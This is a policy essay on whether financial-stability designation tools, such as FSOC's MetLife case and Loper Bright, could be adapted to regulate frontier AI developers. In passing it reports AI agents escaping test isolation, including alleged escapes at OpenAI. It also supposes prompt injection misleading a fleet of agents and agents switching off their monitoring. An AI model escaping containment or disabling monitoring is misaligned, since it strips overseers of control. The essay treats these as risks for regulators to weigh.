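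The auditors argued that the 2008 crisis showed how activities can do damage while the firms behind them are sound. Mortgage lenders had relaxed their lending standards, and investment banks had packaged loans in ways that gave lenders less reason to be careful. These are good examples of harm from a firm's operations, but they make a poor case for designation because many firms did the same things, and designating one would not have affected the rest. The second standard fits best when a firm's activities differ from those of most other firms, which describes a frontier developer better than a mortgage lender.

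An agency that borrowed the standard for AI would have almost no precedent to follow. No decision by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) explains how much interconnectedness is too much, and the only judicial comment is Judge Collyer's passing remark that FSOC's method might have suited this standard. FSOC's 2026 proposal gives little further guidance. Under it, the council would assess the likelihood of distress only under the distress standard, and would remove "destabilizing activities" from its list of vulnerabilities because it finds the term unclear and circular. An AI agency would invite the same criticism if it designated a developer for "dangerous activities" without explaining what made them dangerous.

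### Why section 113 stops at finance

FSOC could not designate OpenAI or Anthropic under either standard, because neither company comes near meeting the 85% test in the U.S. Code. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, $2 billion of it from trading and payments. If its other revenue stayed at $18 billion, its financial revenue would have to reach $102 billion before it qualified. The assets test would be no easier for a company that mostly owns chips and data centers.

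Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonbank companies “predominantly engaged” in financial activities*, a company qualifies if it passes either test in either of its last two fiscal years. The rule also lets FSOC make its own determination, but FSOC cannot lower the 85% threshold because the statute sets it.

FSOC could designate a developer's trading subsidiary if it met the definition by itself, as GE Capital did. The Federal Reserve's standards would then cover the subsidiary but not the laboratory that trained its models. If a company organized itself to evade designation, FSOC could place its financial activities under the Federal Reserve, as GAO notes, but not the rest of its business.

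FSOC can still study AI. Congress told it to identify risks that arise "outside the financial services marketplace", and the 2026 proposal lists deliberate acts by governments and others as sources of risk, so FSOC could monitor the risk of an AI-driven attack on a large bank. It could then advise bank supervisors on how far banks should depend on one model, or ask Congress for a law on developers, but it could not designate a developer without a new statute.

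### Fixed thresholds and findings about one firm

Legislators who put a threshold in a statute make the judgment once, for every firm above it. SB 53 applies to OpenAI without California having to show that the company is dangerous, and evidence that it is safe would not exempt it. The state and the company can argue only about the figures, such as whether a failed training run counts toward the threshold. A discretionary designation requires a judgment about the particular firm, which can demand reasons and challenge them in court.

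Fixed thresholds miss firms that a sensible official would cover, such as the hypothetical laboratory that spends $3 billion a year and has no product. Discretionary powers tend to go unused. FSOC has not used its power since MetLife, and the European Commission and the British Treasury have been slow to use theirs. DORA is the exception. Its supervisors could count contracts that financial firms already had to register, which made designations fairly easy to justify, and their recommendations are not binding, which made designations easy for firms to accept.

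A fixed threshold also gives officials less leverage over firms. Mehta warns that an agency with great power over AI laboratories could punish those that fall out of political favor, and recommends that courts review designations and that laws expire unless legislators renew them.

Federal legislators have so far preferred to sort developers by size. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would set duties such as audits and incident reports in tiers by developer size, and replace varying state rules with national standards.

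International bank regulators use a method between the two. They calculate a score for each bank from set indicators and weights, so most of their judgment goes into designing the formula. FSOC has no formal weights and judges each company separately. According to GAO, regulators can challenge a bank's score but must meet a high standard, especially when a national regulator wants a lower score for a bank in its own jurisdiction.

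Mehta proposes something similar for AI, with a "Systemically Important AI Institution" tier for laboratories whose failure or compromise would have wide effects. One input is a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy and R its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. In an invented example, a laboratory has an unreleased model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, with an A of 0.9 and an R of 0.02. Its ECAR is 5.4 × 10^24. A released model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, with an A of 0.6 and an R of 0.5, has an ECAR of 1.5 × 10^25, nearly three times as high. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations would cover only the first model.

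The formula is an improvement on compute alone, but it depends heavily on what officials believe about reach. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated in July, so the reach term, R, would have been close to zero until they escaped. Mehta would set a small minimum for R and recalculate the score whenever a deployment's reach changes, which helps only if somebody notices the change. Developers would also choose favorable assumptions, as banks do when they estimate their own risks. Bank rules now limit what banks gain from this by requiring a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta would use standard tables for A and R to limit developers' gains in a similar way.

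### An imagined designation of an AI developer

Suppose Congress passed a version of section 113 for AI, with "public safety" in place of "financial stability". A federal agency could designate a developer whose activities could pose a threat to public safety, after considering a list of factors and any other "risk-related factors" that it "deems appropriate". The agency designates a company that sells AI agents to 2,000 businesses, and the company sues, raising the three grounds on which MetLife won.

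FSOC lost on the likelihood of harm because it left out an assessment that its own guidance had promised. An AI agency could avoid making such a promise, but a court would still expect some reason to think that harm might happen. The agency would have better evidence than FSOC did. No insurer of MetLife's size had failed, so FSOC could not point to how customers had behaved in such a case, whereas AI agents have already escaped from tests at several organizations. METR has described one escape in detail, California alleges more than 80 at OpenAI, and government institutes test models for hacking skills. The agency would also need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, because 80 escapes in 1,000 tests would be far more alarming than 80 in ten million, and it could require developers to report that number.

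For financial distress, FSOC's proposal lists measures such as distance to default, which uses market data to estimate how close a company is to failing. Mehta observes that no market data provide a similar estimate of the danger an AI laboratory poses to others. Test results are the nearest substitute. Mehta would weight hours of testing by the testers' independence and their access to the model. Under the paper's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers would count in full if they could examine the model's internals, but as only 200 hours if they had the same access as an ordinary customer. A company with many hours of unrestricted outside testing would have a good response to the agency's concerns.

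Collyer faulted FSOC for adding up exposures without predicting the damage. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it cited only a developer's training compute and its 2,000 customers. It would also need to estimate the losses, as in this example with invented figures. All 2,000 customers have given the developer's AI agents access to their systems, and an attacker finds one message that misleads every agent. If the developer takes a day to notice, 15% of customers suffer a break-in that costs $4 million on average, for a total of $1.2 billion. If it notices within an hour, the attacker reaches only 3% of them, and the total is $240 million.

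The agency's case therefore depends on how quickly the company reacts, which officials can test. Mehta proposes exercises in which one team attacks and another defends while observers measure how long the intruders stay inside. Safeguards have the same role here as collateral did in MetLife's case, so the agency would have to take them into account or show how they could fail, for example because the agents can switch off the monitoring.

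The agency would be taking a risk if it assumed that relying on activities instead of distress made its case easier. Collyer's comment on the activities standard was not part of her ruling, and FSOC's definition of a threat, which required significant damage to the economy, applied to both standards.

The agency should assume that it must consider cost, because the imagined statute contains the words that Collyer relied on. But it would have less evidence on cost than on any other ground, since Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028 and the European Commission could not enforce its rules until August 2026. It would help to look at marginal as well as total costs, as FSOC's 2026 proposal suggests. A developer that already writes a safety framework for California and evaluates its models for the EU would pay only for whatever the new rules added.

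Delay could cost far more than compliance staff. If a new model would bring in $3 billion a year, each month that inspectors held it back would cost the company about $250 million in sales. Rivals would pick up some of those sales, so the cost to the country would be smaller. The agency could reduce both costs by setting a time limit on its reviews. It should also consider whether the expense might weaken the company, a point FSOC ignored. A developer could argue that engineers who write reports have less time to improve security.

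### What *Loper Bright* changed

FSOC had asked Collyer to defer, under the Chevron framework, to its view that the Dodd-Frank Act did not require it to consider cost. That framework required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the framework in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024, and federal courts now decide for themselves what a statute means.

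Even after the ruling, courts review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially. Congress can also give an agency discretion, either by letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". The court then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. A court would therefore defer to the imagined agency on whether its $1.2 billion estimate was sound, but probably not on whether "public safety" includes purely financial losses, unless Congress had let the agency define the term.

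Consistent interpretation also matters more now. Under Chevron, a court could defer to an agency's latest reading of a statute even if it contradicted an earlier one. The U.S. Supreme Court has since said that courts may still learn from an agency's interpretation, especially one that dates from the time of the statute and hasn't changed. FSOC has changed its definition of a threat to financial stability each time it rewrote its guidance, so a court has little reason to give any version much weight. An AI agency that changed its definitions with each administration would have the same problem.

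*Loper Bright* interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so it does not govern how state courts treat New York's new office or Colorado's attorney general. The ruling matters much less for a fixed threshold, because a court can understand 10^26 without an agency's interpretation. A judge could still have to decide what counts as training compute, and would not be bound by the regulator's view.

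### How risk escapes

A designated financial firm can shed risk by selling assets, as GE Capital did. AI capability, by contrast, spreads by copying. A company can gain some of a larger model's ability by training a small model on its output, and anyone can download a model with open weights. In both cases, the original developer keeps all of its capability.

Copying also happens whether or not anyone regulates. Lending moves away from banks partly because capital rules make it expensive there, but Moonshot would have reason to release its Kimi models even if the United States had no AI laws. Lighter rules for American developers would therefore bring much less of the risk back to regulated firms than lighter rules for banks might. An agency also could not follow the weights to their new owners, as FSOC can when one company buys most of a designated firm's assets, because thousands of people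 may have copied the file.

Speed is another difference. FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that the company was under review and designated it 17 months later, after 12 meetings and more than 21,000 pages of submissions. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated three to eight months. If an agency took 17 months to review a single closed model, open-weight models would have caught up with that model at least nine months before the review ended. Designating the developer works better at this pace because it also covers the developer's later models.

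Foreign developers are harder to cover than foreign banks. A foreign bank needs permission from American regulators to take deposits from Americans, while a foreign laboratory can publish its model weights on a website. One proposal published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, would bind foreign AI firms to the rules of an American self-regulatory body without giving them votes or board seats. It would also require companies that deploy open-weight models to follow the rules of the body's government supervisor. The duty on deployers is more practical because American courts have power over an American cloud company that hosts a Chinese model. State laws on frontier developers don't cover such a company. A federal draft from June 2026 would also have left most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political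 Opposition* (2026).

Mehta would copy the Basel Committee, which sets bank standards that each country's supervisors apply. Mehta accepts that full agreement is unrealistic, but argues that common minimum rules in the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction "would go a long way" toward deterring regulatory havens. That is plausible for developers that want to sell in those markets, but optimistic for open-weight models. The rules would not cover the developer of the leading open-weight model unless the third jurisdiction is China.

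### Who accepts the analogy with finance

AI governance researchers have already borrowed vocabulary from financial regulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) starts its account of systemic risk from the BIS definition, which concerns disruption to financial services that could seriously harm the real economy. It adds the OECD's idea of a serious AI hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or disaster. The two fit together awkwardly because the BIS definition requires damage to the financial system, while a single AI system can create an OECD hazard without any disruption spreading between institutions.

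Mehta draws the analogy in the most detail and explains where it fails. An auditor can check a bank's balance sheet because assets must equal liabilities plus equity, but no such identity exists for a model's capability. AI capabilities change over weeks or months, while credit cycles last years. A central bank can lend in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent way to contain a misaligned system that has spread. Mehta concedes that ratios and buffers borrowed from finance could create false assurance, and would treat them as measurements to test in a pilot. These objections are strong against copying capital ratios but weaker against designation itself, which requires a good reason to single out a firm, not a precise measure of its risk.

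American policymakers have focused on a different financial model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that regulates brokers under the SEC's supervision. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Supporters writing in Lawfare argue that financial regulators have refined this approach for nearly a century. They add that part of the infrastructure for an AI version already exists, since every major frontier laboratory except xAI belongs to the same industry forum. The Cato Institute sees "real appeal" in the comparison but warns that there is "no AI Governance for Dummies".

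The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, warns that if developers pay for their own evaluators, the arrangement will resemble the one in which bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies. That arrangement led the public to lose trust in the agencies in 2008. The paper also notes that FINRA tries to limit conflicts of interest with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but that the public members can develop conflicts too.

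The other problem is secrecy, because an examination of a frontier model might produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever done. That would complicate any designation that officials must justify in public. A court could read the evidence under seal, as Collyer did with MetLife's confidential business information, but other developers would then learn less about what to avoid.
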